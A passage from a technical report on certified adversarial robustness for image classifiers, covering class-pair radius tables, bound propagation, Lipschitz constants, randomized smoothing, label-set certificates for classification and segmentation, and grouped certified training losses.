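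The car and truck entries depend on the direction. A truck owner saves money if the camera sees a car, so this entry keeps the full 8/255. A car driver who pays the truck rate can claim a refund and has no reason to cause the mistake. If another trial shows a worthwhile gain in accuracy, this entry can fall to zero. The result is:

| Class of the input | Label "cat" | Label "dog" | Label "car" | Label "truck" |
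|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | – | 2/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| dog | 2/255 | – | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| car | 8/255 | 8/255 | – | 0 |
| truck | 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 | – |

The last step is to check the table. If each pair uses the larger of its two entries in both directions, the three pairs among cat, dog and either vehicle have radii 2/255, 8/255 and 8/255, while all three pairs among car, truck and either animal have radius 8/255. The two largest radii are equal in each group of three, so the network cannot use a third label to separate a strict pair. If the closest car and truck were 6/255 apart, the 8/255 radius around the truck would include the car. At most one of the two pictures could then be verified, and the designer would need to count such cases before keeping the entry.

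## Certifying an input pair by pair

A designer with a radius table can check an existing network against it before training a new one. Ordinary certification already involves testing each wrong label separately, so the only change is to give each test its own radius. All three families of certification methods allow this, but they differ in how much they can prove about a network not trained for this purpose.

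### Lower bounds on the margins

Take a picture of a cat and the toll-gate table, which requires a radius of 2/255 against "dog" and 8/255 against "car" and "truck". Bound propagation gives a lower bound on the margin of "cat" over each other label within a ball of a chosen size. One pass at 8/255 covers the two vehicles, and another at 2/255 covers the dog. With invented numbers:

| Lower bound on the margin of "cat" | Over "dog" | Over "car" | Over "truck" |
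|---|---|---|---|
| Within 8/255 | −0.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Within 2/255 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The ordinary certificate at 8/255 fails because the bound for the label "dog" is not positive at that radius. The picture still satisfies its row of the radius table, since the bound for each label is positive at the radius the table requires for that label. An entry of zero needs no extra pass because the scores of the unperturbed picture are enough to check it.

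With interval bounds, each distinct radius needs its own pass, because the intervals in every layer depend on the radius. Wang and colleagues are therefore slightly too optimistic when they state that several radii take no more computation than one because the verifier still bounds each margin only once. However, each pass is fast, and starting with the largest radius can save some passes, because a proof for 8/255 also covers 2/255.

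A verifier can bound the margin between two classes more tightly by subtracting their last-layer scores before bounding them. Suppose a feature h lies between 1 and 2, the cat score is 3h and the dog score is 2h. Bounding the scores separately puts the cat score between 3 and 6 and the dog score between 2 and 4, which only guarantees a margin of at least 3 − 4 = −1. Subtracting first gives a margin of h, which is at least 1. This adds almost no computation and helps most when two classes rely on the same features, as confusable classes often do.

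Zhang and Evans use sharper bounds. Their networks consist of neurons that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The verifier replaces each neuron with linear inequalities that allow every true output and some impossible ones. It then computes a lower bound on the margin for each wrong label. Zhang and Evans used this calculation to get their per-pair figures for a uniformly trained MNIST network, without retraining it. But in the worst case the computation grows with the square of the network's size, which limits the method to small networks.

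A designer can find the largest provable radius for a pair by repeatedly halving the search range. Five more passes narrow a range of 8/255 to 0.25/255.

### A Lipschitz constant for each pair

Let Kᵢⱼ be a Lipschitz constant of the margin fᵢ − fⱼ, where fᵢ is the score of class i. Moving the input by a distance r lowers the margin by at most Kᵢⱼ times r. The label therefore cannot become j within the radius

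rᵢⱼ = (fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / Kᵢⱼ.

In their simplest construction, Leino and colleagues add the Lipschitz constants of the two scores, which assumes that one score falls while the other rises, both as fast as possible. They then replace the sum with the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the scores, which is never larger. In the L2 norm, this constant is at most the distance between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer, multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of all earlier layers combined.

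The cat picture from the first section had a margin of 0.8 over "dog" and 4.5 over "truck". With the common constant of √2, the radii were 0.57 and 3.2. If the pair constants are instead 0.5 for cat and dog and 1.25 for cat and truck, the radii grow to 1.6 and 3.6. The radius for cat and dog grows much more because these easily confused classes have similar weight vectors, so the difference between their scores changes slowly. The designer should therefore compute the pair constants before relaxing a pair, since its radius may already be large enough.

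The constants do not depend on the input, so after computing them once, the designer can check a whole row of the table with a single run of the network. Leino and colleagues estimate each layer's constant with the power method, an iterative procedure that approaches the true value from below, so stopping it too early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large.

For most existing networks, however, the product of the layer constants is too large to be useful. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that the product is about 23 billion for an ordinarily trained ResNet-110, a common image classifier, which makes the certified radius practically zero. The steepest slope they found by searching near the test images was only 235, but that figure cannot replace the product in a proof because the search may have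 missed steeper places. For LiResNet, a network built to keep its constants small, the product was 37 and the steepest slope found was 22.

### Pairwise and groupwise radii from smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier that can recognise noisy images, although *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that classifiers typically need changes to their training to do this.

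Let p be the probability of the top label under noise of strength σ, and pⱼ the probability of a forbidden label j. Xin and colleagues define the pairwise radius as

rⱼ = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(pⱼ)).

This is Cohen and colleagues' formula with the forbidden label j in place of the runner-up. Moving the input by a distance r lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by at most r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) by at most r/σ, so the two values cannot meet within rⱼ. A third label may overtake the original one within that distance, but j still has a lower probability than the original label and cannot win the vote.

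The groupwise radius protects against a set of forbidden labels and uses the probability of the most likely label in the set. Adding labels to the set cannot lower this probability, so it cannot enlarge the radius, which explains the earlier ordering theorem. The groupwise radius equals the pairwise radius if the set contains only one label, and the ordinary radius if it contains every wrong label.

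Suppose the noise strength is 0.5 and a picture gets the label "cat" with probability 0.70, "dog" with 0.25 and "truck" with 0.03. Seven other labels share the remaining 0.02. Since Φ⁻¹(0.70) = 0.52, Φ⁻¹(0.25) = −0.67 and Φ⁻¹(0.03) = −1.88, the radii are:

- 0.25 × (0.52 + 0.67) = 0.30 against any change of label
- 0.25 × (0.52 + 1.88) = 0.60 against "truck", and so against every label except "dog"

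This picture meets the requirements of a table that sets a radius of 0.25 between cat and dog and 0.5 for all other pairs, but not those of a uniform radius of 0.5.

The difference is greatest when two confusable labels almost tie. If the probabilities are 0.48 for "cat", 0.45 for "dog" and 0.03 for "truck", the radius is only 0.02 against any change but 0.46 against a change to "truck". The answer "cat" is then almost arbitrary, and the result is better described by a certificate for the pair {cat, dog}, which the next section explains.

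### The certification algorithm

Xin and colleagues estimate these probabilities from random samples. The designer chooses an error probability α, for instance 0.001, and a set of forbidden labels. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies of the input, and take the most frequent label as the top label.
2. Classify a much larger number of fresh noisy copies, and count how often each label appears.
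3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the top label's probability that is wrong with probability at most α. Multiply Φ⁻¹ of this bound by σ to get the standard estimate.
4. Compute a more cautious lower bound for the top label that is wrong with probability at most α/2.
5. Compute an upper confidence bound for every forbidden label. With k forbidden labels, each bound may be wrong with probability at most α/(2k). Keep the largest of these upper bounds.
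6. Put the bounds from steps 4 and 5 into the two-probability formula to get the cost-sensitive estimate.
7. Return the top label with the larger of the two estimates, or abstain if neither is positive.

The first sample has to be separate because a label that wins by luck would also have too high a count in that sample. For the pairwise radius, k is 1.

Here are the results for the cat picture if 10,000 noisy copies happen to match the true probabilities exactly and α is 0.001:

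| Estimate | With known probabilities | From 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Any change, using only the top label's probability | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Any change, using both probabilities | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Any label except "dog" (eight forbidden labels) | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The standard estimate assumes that one rival label has all the probability outside the top label, instead of counting the other labels. This assumption is far too pessimistic if a permitted label has most of that probability. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* describes it as a standard simplification.

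The algorithm still computes the standard estimate because it is sometimes larger. The standard estimate needs only one confidence bound, which can use the whole error probability. If all 10,000 copies get the label "cat", for example, the standard estimate is 1.60, while the cost-sensitive estimate with eight forbidden labels is 1.57 because it also has to allow for labels that never appeared. Both are valid lower bounds on the same true radius, so the larger one is more informative.

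Xin and colleagues measured how often the standard estimate is larger than the cost-sensitive one for cat pictures in CIFAR-10. With a network trained on noisy pictures, it was larger for 0.9% of pictures when one label was forbidden and for 22.1% when all nine other labels were. The cost-sensitive estimate therefore matters most when few labels are forbidden.

Returning the larger estimate slightly raises the risk of error. Xin and colleagues prove that each estimate is wrong with probability at most α, but their proof does not cover the larger of the two. The result can be wrong only if the lower bound from step 3 fails, with probability at most α, or the upper bound from step 5 fails, with probability at most α/2. The more cautious bound from step 4 adds no further risk, because it fails only when the step 3 bound also fails. The total error probability is therefore at most 1.5α. A designer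 who needs an error probability of at most 0.001 can set α to two thirds of that value.

### Dividing the error probability among many labels

Xin and colleagues divide the error probability because they do not know in advance which forbidden label is most likely. The probability that at least one of the k upper bounds fails is at most α/2, and the top label's bound adds at most another α/2.

This division is safe but stricter than necessary for a single groupwise radius. Suppose "truck" is the most likely forbidden label. The algorithm keeps the largest upper bound, which is at least as high as the bound for "truck", so it is too low only if the bound for "truck" fails. Each label can therefore have the full α/2. The same argument applies when the designer only wants to know whether a picture satisfies its whole row. If it does not, at least one label breaks the requirement, and the check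 misses this only if the bound for that label or for the top label fails. The designer needs the division when reporting several pairwise radii for one picture that must all hold at once.

In the cat example, dropping the division raises the radius by only about 0.003. The effect is larger with many classes and few noisy copies. With a thousand classes, 998 of them forbidden, and only 1,000 noisy copies, the same label frequencies give a radius of about 0.47 with the division and 0.50 without it.

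Delattre and colleagues reduce the same loss with class partitioning, which they developed for the ordinary radius. Their method sorts the labels into buckets after a first sample of 100 copies. The top label and the runner-up each get a bucket, and all other labels share one. As long as the shared bucket has a higher count than the runner-up, the method moves the shared bucket's most frequent labels into buckets of their own. It then draws 10,000 fresh copies and divides the error probability among the buckets instead of the labels. An upper bound on the shared bucket's probability also holds for every label in it, since no label can be more likely than its whole bucket.

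On 500 ImageNet images, the method typically needed only three to five buckets for 1,000 classes. It did about as well as the standard estimate at small radii and the fully divided estimate at large radii, without further runs of the network. For a radius table, the designer would leave out the permitted label and sort only the forbidden labels into buckets. In the example with 998 forbidden labels, putting "truck" in one bucket and the rest in another would also give a radius of about 0.50.

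Delattre and colleagues warn against assigning α/2 to each of the two bounds, and report a counterexample. But the procedure they criticise uses the same counts to choose both labels and to compute the bounds. The argument for dropping the division requires choosing the top label from a separate sample, as in the algorithm of Xin and colleagues.

### The number of network runs

Certifying several pairs by smoothing takes no more network runs than certifying one, because all the radii come from the same counts. But smoothing still takes thousands of runs per picture. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most of them with a quick test calibrated on a sample of ordinary inputs. On ImageNet, at an L2 radius of 0.14, full smoothing certified 70% of the pictures with 1,950 runs each. The quick test certified 56% with one run each, not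 counting the 50 runs that chose the label.

However, the quick test gives a weaker guarantee. It limits how often the system approves an altered picture with a changed label. In this experiment, the limit is 5% on average over all inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the limit does not hold for each class separately. The errors could therefore all fall on one rare and dangerous pair, such as malignant lesions labelled benign, which is the kind of pair a radius table should protect.

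### When the true class is unknown

The algorithm of Xin and colleagues needs the true class to determine which labels are forbidden, so it works as described only on a test set. Leino and Fredrikson criticise an earlier smoothing certificate for the same dependence and require that certification work without the true label.

Once the system is in use, an attacker may also have altered a picture before the system receives it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, points out that clean and attacked inputs can both receive certificates. If an attacker changes a picture of a truck so much that it lies well inside the region labelled "car", the altered picture may have a large certified radius for the wrong answer. A certificate can only rule out that the picture was made from a nearby one that the system labels differently.

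### Reading the table in transposed form

If the table is asymmetric, the system must choose between two entries for each pair. The following derivation is original to this report.

Let x be the original picture and z the picture the system receives. The network labels x as j and z as i. The table entry εⱼᵢ is meant to guarantee that no change of size εⱼᵢ or less can switch a picture's label from j to i. To enforce this at z, the system needs a certificate against label j with radius εⱼᵢ, which is a proof that no picture within εⱼᵢ of z has the label j. If the proof succeeds, x must be farther than εⱼᵢ from z, so the attacker made a larger change than the table covers.

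The entry εᵢⱼ, which stands in the row of the predicted label, concerns changes in the opposite direction.

In use, the system therefore reads the column of the predicted label instead of its row, which amounts to using the transposed table. The toll-gate table requires 8/255 from truck to car and zero from car to truck. Its transposed form is:

| Predicted label | Radius against "cat" | Against "dog" | Against "car" | Against "truck" |
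|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | – | 2/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| dog | 2/255 | – | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| car | 8/255 | 8/255 | – | 8/255 |
| truck | 8/255 | 8/255 | 0 | – |

Suppose a truck owner changes each colour value in a picture by up to 5/255 and the network labels the result "car". If the system uses the original table's row for "car", the radius against "truck" is zero, so it doesn't check that pair. It accepts the altered picture if the picture is safe against "cat" and "dog", and the owner pays the lower toll. The transposed table requires a proof that no picture within 8/255 of the altered one is labelled "truck". The unaltered picture has that label and is at most 5/255 away, so the proof must fail, and the system can refer the altered picture to a person.

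Zargarbashi and colleagues make a similar reversal with the inverse ball, their term for the set of original inputs that an attacker could have changed into the received input. For an ordinary norm ball, the inverse ball is the same ball centred on the received input. The two differ if the attacker can only insert words into a text, because the defender has to consider deletions. In a radius table, every ball is symmetric, but the permitted radius depends on the direction of the label change.

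If the system accepts only inputs that pass the transposed check, the guarantee also covers originals that have no certificate of their own. The guarantee still concerns the label the network assigns, not the true class, so if the network classifies the unaltered truck as a car, the check may succeed and the owner still pays too little.

The transposed check also changes which pictures benefit from a smaller entry. On the test set, the zero from car to truck makes pictures of cars easier to verify. In use, it helps pictures that the system labels "truck", while those it labels "car" must meet the full radius against "truck". Verified error computed from the rows therefore does not predict how often the system will abstain. The designer can estimate the abstention rate by running the transposed check on the unaltered test pictures.

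When the radius ε is the same for every class pair, certifying an input within ε/2 is enough, provided the system would also have accepted the original input. By the overlap argument, two inputs with different labels that are each certified within ε/2 must be more than ε apart. When the radii differ, the point halfway between the two inputs may have a third label, as in the earlier example with classes A, B and C. Halving every radius is therefore safe only if the table is symmetric and meets the ultrametric condition. For other tables, the system should check the full transposed radius.

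## Certifying a set of labels instead of one

When a network can hardly decide between "cat" and "dog", a small perturbation can switch its answer from one to the other, even if the picture is clearly not a truck. The system could answer "cat or dog" instead. Leino and Fredrikson build classifiers that return, for each input, a set of labels that no small perturbation can change, or reject the input if they find no such set.

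### Top-k robustness and its relaxations

Let Fᵏ(x) be the set of the k labels with the highest scores at the input x. A network is top-k robust at x if this set stays the same throughout the ball:

Fᵏ(x′) = Fᵏ(x) for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The order of the labels within the set may change. For k = 1, this is the ordinary certificate.

A larger k can make the requirement harder to meet. Suppose a picture scores 5.0 for cat, 2.0 for dog and 1.9 for truck, and no perturbation in the ball can change the difference between two scores by more than 1. Cat always keeps the highest score, so the network is top-1 robust. But truck's score can rise above dog's, which changes the top two labels from {cat, dog} to {cat, truck}, so the network is not top-2 robust. Fixing k at 2 would therefore reject this picture even though no perturbation in the ball can change its top label.

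Leino and Fredrikson define relaxed top-K robustness, which lets k differ between inputs. An input passes if, for at least one k from 1 to K, the set of the network's k highest-scoring labels stays the same throughout the ball around that input. Every input with an ordinary certificate passes with k = 1. The printed formula would let k vary between points in the same ball, but the paper's explanation and proofs use a single k for the whole ball. K must be smaller than the number of classes. Otherwise every input would pass, because the set of all labels never changes.

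Relaxed top-K robustness still allows a set such as "cat or truck". Affinity robustness also requires the certified set to lie inside one of the designer's affinity sets. If each affinity set contains only one label, this is the ordinary certificate.

### Computing the margin

For a candidate set of the top k labels, the verifier computes

fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) − εKᵢⱼ

for every label i inside the set and every label j outside it. Here Kᵢⱼ is the Lipschitz constant of fᵢ − fⱼ, as in the previous section, and is unrelated to the largest set size K. The smallest of these values is the margin of the set.

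If the margin is positive, every label in the set scores higher than every label outside it throughout the ball, so the set cannot change.

Take the cat picture with scores of 5.0 for cat, 4.2 for dog and 0.5 for truck. Let the constants be 0.5 for cat and dog and 1.25 for the other two pairs, and let ε be 2:

| Comparison | Difference in score | Largest possible change | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
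| Cat over dog | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Cat over truck | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Dog over truck | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

The set {cat} has a margin of −0.2 because the score for dog may exceed the score for cat. The set {cat, dog} has a margin of 1.2 because only the two comparisons with truck matter. The classifier can therefore certify "cat or dog" within a distance of 2.

As in the networks of Leino and colleagues, an extra output rejects inputs. Its score is now the highest class score minus the largest margin of any permitted set. In the example this is 5.0 − 1.2 = 3.8, which is below the cat's score, so the classifier accepts the picture. If no affinity set contains both cat and dog, only {cat} is left. The extra output then has the highest score, 5.0 + 0.2 = 5.2, so the classifier rejects the picture.

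The proof relies on software to compute the constants correctly. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found errors in the program of Leino and colleagues, whose method the set certificate extends. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which hardly affects its answers. The program then computed constants that were far too small and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the supposedly certified test digits. This attack needs a specially prepared network, so it mainly endangers people who download networks from strangers. Tobler and colleagues' own certifier has a computer-checked proof of its code and computes a constant for each pair of classes, which the set margin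 also needs.

### What a certified set guarantees

A radius table has to be transposed for use on inputs that an attacker may already have altered, but a certified set can be used as it is. If the system certifies {cat, dog} for the picture it receives, every picture within ε has the same top two labels, including the unaltered original. The network would therefore have labelled the original "cat" or "dog", even if the original has no certificate of its own.

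The attacker can still affect how precise the answer is. The classifier may certify {cat} for the original picture but only {cat, dog} for the altered one, or it may reject the altered one. But the two certified sets cannot contradict each other, because one always contains the other.

The set certificate can also be stricter than the designer needs. Suppose the scores are 3.0 for cat, 2.7 for dog and 2.4 for truck, and each difference can change by up to 0.5. The truck score cannot overtake the cat score, so the picture satisfies a radius table that allows confusion between cats and dogs. But {cat} is not certifiable because dog may overtake cat, and {cat, dog} is not certifiable because truck may overtake dog. A designer who only wants to exclude "truck" should therefore try the pairwise check before rejecting the picture.

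### Results on satellite images and everyday objects

Leino and Fredrikson trained a separate small network for each guarantee, at an L2 radius of 0.141, and averaged ten runs. For Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they took the single-label figures from earlier work. The last column below is the certified accuracy divided by the share of accepted pictures:

| Dataset and permitted sets | Certified accuracy | Rejected | Correct among accepted |
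|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, single labels | 74.9% | 20.4% | 94% |
| EuroSAT, each class with highway and river | 79.8% | 17.0% | 96% |
| EuroSAT, also annual with permanent crops | 81.9% | 15.1% | 96% |
| EuroSAT, any set of up to three | 90.8% | 7.3% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100, single labels | 28.1% | 64.0% | 78% |
| CIFAR-100, sets within a superclass | 32.3% | 59.9% | 81% |
| CIFAR-100, any set of up to five | 36.0% | 56.2% | 82% |
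| Tiny-ImageNet, single labels | 22.4% | 63.9% | 62% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, any set of up to five | 27.7% | 44.7% | 50% |

Each network has its own criterion for a correct answer, and a larger set has more chances to contain the true label. If several sets pass for the same picture, the largest counts. The rise from 28.1% to 36.0% therefore does not mean the network recognises more objects. On EuroSAT, the two networks with affinity sets also used a different training loss from the single-label network, which may explain part of their gain. The three CIFAR-100 networks used the same loss.

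On Tiny-ImageNet, allowing sets of up to five labels increased the share of accepted pictures by 19 percentage points but certified accuracy by only 5. Half of the certified sets did not contain the true label.

The gain on EuroSAT is easier to interpret. The single-label network rejected 39% of the highway pictures, about twice its average rejection rate, and the network with sets of up to three labels certified 72% of these. For example, it might label a road through a field "highway or annual crop", and both labels are correct.

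On CIFAR-100, 78% of the sets certified by the network that allows up to five labels per set fell inside a single superclass, although the network was not trained on superclasses. Many sets group similar classes, such as oak, maple, pine and willow, but others combine unrelated ones, such as "keyboard or snake" and "crab or motorcycle". If the 78% includes single-label sets, which always fit inside a superclass, the percentage is lower for larger sets.

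Discarding the other 22% of the sets would raise the rejection rate from 56.2% to as much as 66%, slightly above that of the single-label network. The network trained with superclasses rejected only 59.9%, so it is better to decide on the permitted sets before training.

Leino and Fredrikson also looked for evidence that the looser requirement produces a better network. The network that allows sets of up to five labels certified a single label for 5% of the CIFAR-100 pictures that the single-label network rejected, or about 3% of all test pictures. But they don't report how many pictures lost their single-label certificate, so the net effect is unclear.

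### Following one label among the top k

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) had already certified top-k predictions in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*. Their certificate shows that one given label stays among the k most likely labels under noise.

The given label drops out of the top k only if k rivals overtake it. If t labels have a combined probability of s, the least likely of them has a probability of at most s/t. The given label therefore stays in the top k as long as its lowest possible probability exceeds s/t, where s is the highest possible combined probability of the t weakest of its k strongest rivals. As the radius grows, the label's lowest possible probability falls and s/t rises, so the certificate holds up to the radius where the two are equal. The algorithm tries every t from 1 to k and keeps the largest radius.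 On ImageNet, at an L2 radius of 0.5, the true label provably stayed first for 46.6% of the images, in the top three for 57.8% and in the top five for 62.8%.

This is the smoothing certificate that Leino and Fredrikson criticise for needing the true label. They point out that certifying the predicted label instead would defeat the purpose, because any of the top k labels may be the right one. Certifying all k labels and taking the smallest radius gives top-k robustness for a fixed k, which is not a relaxation. Relaxed top-K robustness requires repeating the check for every k up to K.

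Jia and colleagues describe confidence bounds that hold for all labels at once, so a single sample of 100,000 noisy copies can serve for all K² checks. Leino and Fredrikson's estimate of about a minute per picture is too pessimistic because it is based on a separate sample of 100,000 copies for each check.

### Merging labels before the vote

A simpler way to certify "cat or dog" with smoothing is to count both labels as one. Suppose the noise strength is 0.5 and a picture gets the label "cat" with probability 0.50, "dog" with 0.45 and "car" with 0.05. The merged label has a probability of 0.95, so its certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 0.82. The pairwise radius of cat against car is only 0.25 × (Φ⁻¹(0.50) − Φ⁻¹(0.05)) = 0.41.

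However, the larger radius applies only to the merged vote. At a distance of 0.7, the probability of "car" can rise to 0.40. If "cat" and "dog" then have 0.30 each, the merged label still wins by 0.60 to 0.40, but "car" is the most likely single label. A system that certifies the merged label but acts on the most likely single label can therefore treat a perturbed picture within the certified radius as a car.

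The merged vote does give some protection to the single label. With only these three labels, "car" cannot come first while its probability is below one third, because "cat" and "dog" then share more than two thirds and one of them must have more than a third. The probability of "car" cannot reach one third within a distance of 0.5 × (Φ⁻¹(0.95) − Φ⁻¹(2/3)) = 0.61. The same picture thus has five different radii:

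| Guarantee | Radius |
|---|---|
| The most likely label is "cat" | 0.03 |
| The two most likely labels are "cat" and "dog" | 0.38 |
| "Cat" is more likely than "car" | 0.41 |
| The most likely label is "cat" or "dog" | 0.61 |
| "Cat" and "dog" together have a majority | 0.82 |

With 10,000 noisy copies and an error probability of 0.001, the last radius falls to about 0.79. The designer must choose which labels to merge either in advance or using a separate sample, as with the top label.

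### Coarser labels for uncertain pixels

Merged labels are especially useful in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image, for instance as road, car or person. A single uncertain pixel would prevent the whole image from being certified. The SegCertify method therefore abstains on every pixel where no label has a probability above a threshold τ. All other pixels keep their labels within an L2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(τ).

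Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, replace some of these abstentions with coarser labels. They use a tree in which "bus" belongs to "vehicle" and "vehicle" belongs to "dynamic obstacle". Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the network on a few noisy copies, such as ten, and average the class probabilities for each pixel.
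2. Compare the two most likely classes. The smaller the gap between them, the coarser the level chosen for the pixel.
3. Run the network on many fresh copies, and replace each predicted class with its ancestor at the chosen level.
4. Test whether the resulting label has a probability above τ, and abstain if the test fails.

The tests are strict because they must hold for all pixels at once. An image from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, has about 2.1 million pixels, so each test is allowed only about one 2.1-millionth of the total error probability. With τ = 0.75, 100 copies and a total error probability of 0.001, at least 98 of the copies must agree on a pixel's label.

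Certified accuracy cannot fairly compare fine and coarse labels, because labelling every pixel "everything" would score 100%. Anani and colleagues propose certified information gain instead. If the certified label is correct and covers G of the n classes, the pixel scores

1 − log G / log n.

A wrong label or an abstention scores 0, and the final score is the average over all pixels. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a correct label scores 1 if it covers a single class, 0.76 if it covers two, and 0.53 if it covers four. If every label is a single class, the final score equals certified accuracy.

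The table compares SegCertify with the hierarchical method on 200 images per dataset:

| Dataset | L2 radius | Pixels without a label | Certified information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, 19 classes | 0.17 | 7% → 5% | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| Cityscapes | 0.82 | 39% → 28% | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| PASCAL-Context, 59 classes | 0.82 | 59% → 55% | 0.12 → 0.13 |
| COCO-Stuff, 171 classes | 0.41 | 31% → 25% | 0.53 → 0.56 |
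| COCO-Stuff | 0.82 | 61% → 50% | 0.26 → 0.29 |

The method labels many pixels that would otherwise have no label, but it adds only modest information because the new labels are coarse and some are wrong. Much of the benefit comes at the edges of objects. On Cityscapes, at the smallest radius tested, abstentions fell from 19.3% to 13.7% of edge pixels and from 5.1% to 3.7% of other pixels. These gains may be slightly too high because Anani and colleagues chose the gap thresholds on 100 of the test images. They also trained the networks with noise of strength 0.25, while the radius of 0.82 requires noise of strength 0.5, which helps explain the low scores at that radius.

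Information gain also does not measure harm. On Cityscapes, the predicted labels of some pixels fluctuate between "building" and "person", and the tree merges these as "obstacle". This label may be enough to make a car brake, but not to predict whether the obstacle will step into the road. A wrong certified label gets the same score as an abstention, although it is usually more dangerous. The designer should therefore review the groups in the tree for harm, as with a radius table.

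### Other ways to reduce abstentions

Abstention rate alone is a poor measure of quality. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) compares ordinary noise with noise that follows semantic variation in images of faces. At a noise strength of 0.5, the semantic noise reduced abstentions from 40.1% to 13.8% of pixels without using coarser labels. At a strength of 1.0, ordinary noise led to fewer abstentions than semantic noise (8.8% against 30.6%), but its certified overlap with the correct regions was only 2.1%, compared with 35.6% for semantic noise.

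Some methods reduce abstentions by changing the guarantee. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025), the guarantee covers perturbations drawn at random from the ball and permits a small failure rate. The paper reports that 0.08% of Cityscapes pixels remain uncertain at a radius of 0.82, against 28% for the hierarchical method, but the two figures are not comparable because the guarantees differ.

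Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, obtain a worst-case guarantee from Lipschitz bounds. They certify a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image in less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than smoothing. Because all pixels share the attacker's budget, they can also limit how many labels an attack changes. For the L2 norm, they sort the pixels by certified radius and add up the squared radii, smallest first, until the next one would push the sum above the square of the attack radius. If three pixels have radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 and the attack radius is 0.5, the first two squares add up to 0.25, which uses the whole budget, so the attacker can change at most two of the three labels.

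Massena and colleagues use single classes, but the calculation would also work with groups of classes. Each pixel's radius would then come from the margin over the best label outside the group instead of over the runner-up.

### Sets that usually contain the true label

Conformal prediction also returns sets of labels, but its guarantee concerns correctness instead of stability. It uses labelled examples to set a score threshold and returns every label whose score reaches it. The set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, on average over inputs like the examples. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) uses certified bounds on the scores to extend this guarantee to worst-case perturbations within a given radius.

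This would address the problem on Tiny-ImageNet, where half of the stable sets missed the true label, but the sets can become large. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) notes that protection against attacks can make them larger even on unaltered inputs. A conformal set may also contain both "cat" and "truck", since the method does not restrict it to one class group. If these labels call for different actions, the system still has to refer the picture to a person.

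## Training a network for several radii

A designer can check any network against a radius table, but if training for a uniform radius has raised clean error, only different training can lower it. Researchers have tried three approaches: a single network with a separate loss term for each radius, a tree of networks with one radius per split, and a cost matrix that gives harmless mistakes no weight in training.

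### How uniform training treats similar classes

A loss measures how badly a network does on a picture, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Certified training computes the loss from guaranteed lower bounds on the margins within the ball. If mⱼ is the lower bound on the margin over label j, the loss is

log(1 + Σⱼ e^(−mⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all wrong labels. No perturbation in the ball can push the true loss above this value, because every true margin is at least as large as its bound.

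For the cat picture, the margin bounds at 8/255 were −0.6 over dog, 1.1 over car and 0.9 over truck. The exponentials of the negated bounds are 1.82, 0.33 and 0.41. Each training step pushes a margin up in proportion to its exponential, so the margin over dog receives 71% of the total push. If the designer needs a radius of only 2/255 between cats and dogs, most of the training on this picture goes toward a larger radius than necessary.

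### One network with a grouped loss

Wang and colleagues split the loss into an outer term and an inner term and train the network to minimize their sum. The outer term contains the margins over labels in other class groups, bounded at the large radius. The inner term contains the margins over the other labels in the same group, bounded at the small radius.

A specification matrix selects the margins for each term. Each row gives the coefficients by which to multiply the class scores. For a picture of a cat, with animals in one group and vehicles in the other, the matrices are:

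| Row | Outer matrix (cat, dog, car, truck) | Inner matrix (cat, dog, car, truck) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Dog | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 0, 0 |
| Car | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Truck | 1, 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

For a picture of a cat, the "truck" row of the outer matrix gives the cat score minus the truck score. The two matrices add up to the single matrix used in ordinary certified training. For a picture of a truck, the outer matrix would have nonzero rows for cat and dog, and the inner matrix would have one only for car.

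A zero row produces a margin of zero, which adds e⁰ = 1 to the sum inside the logarithm. The outer loss for the cat is then log(2 + 0.33 + 0.41), and it can never fall below log 2, however safe the picture is. The extra 1 also weakens training by reducing the combined push on the two vehicle margins from 0.74/1.74 = 0.43 to 0.74/2.74 = 0.27.

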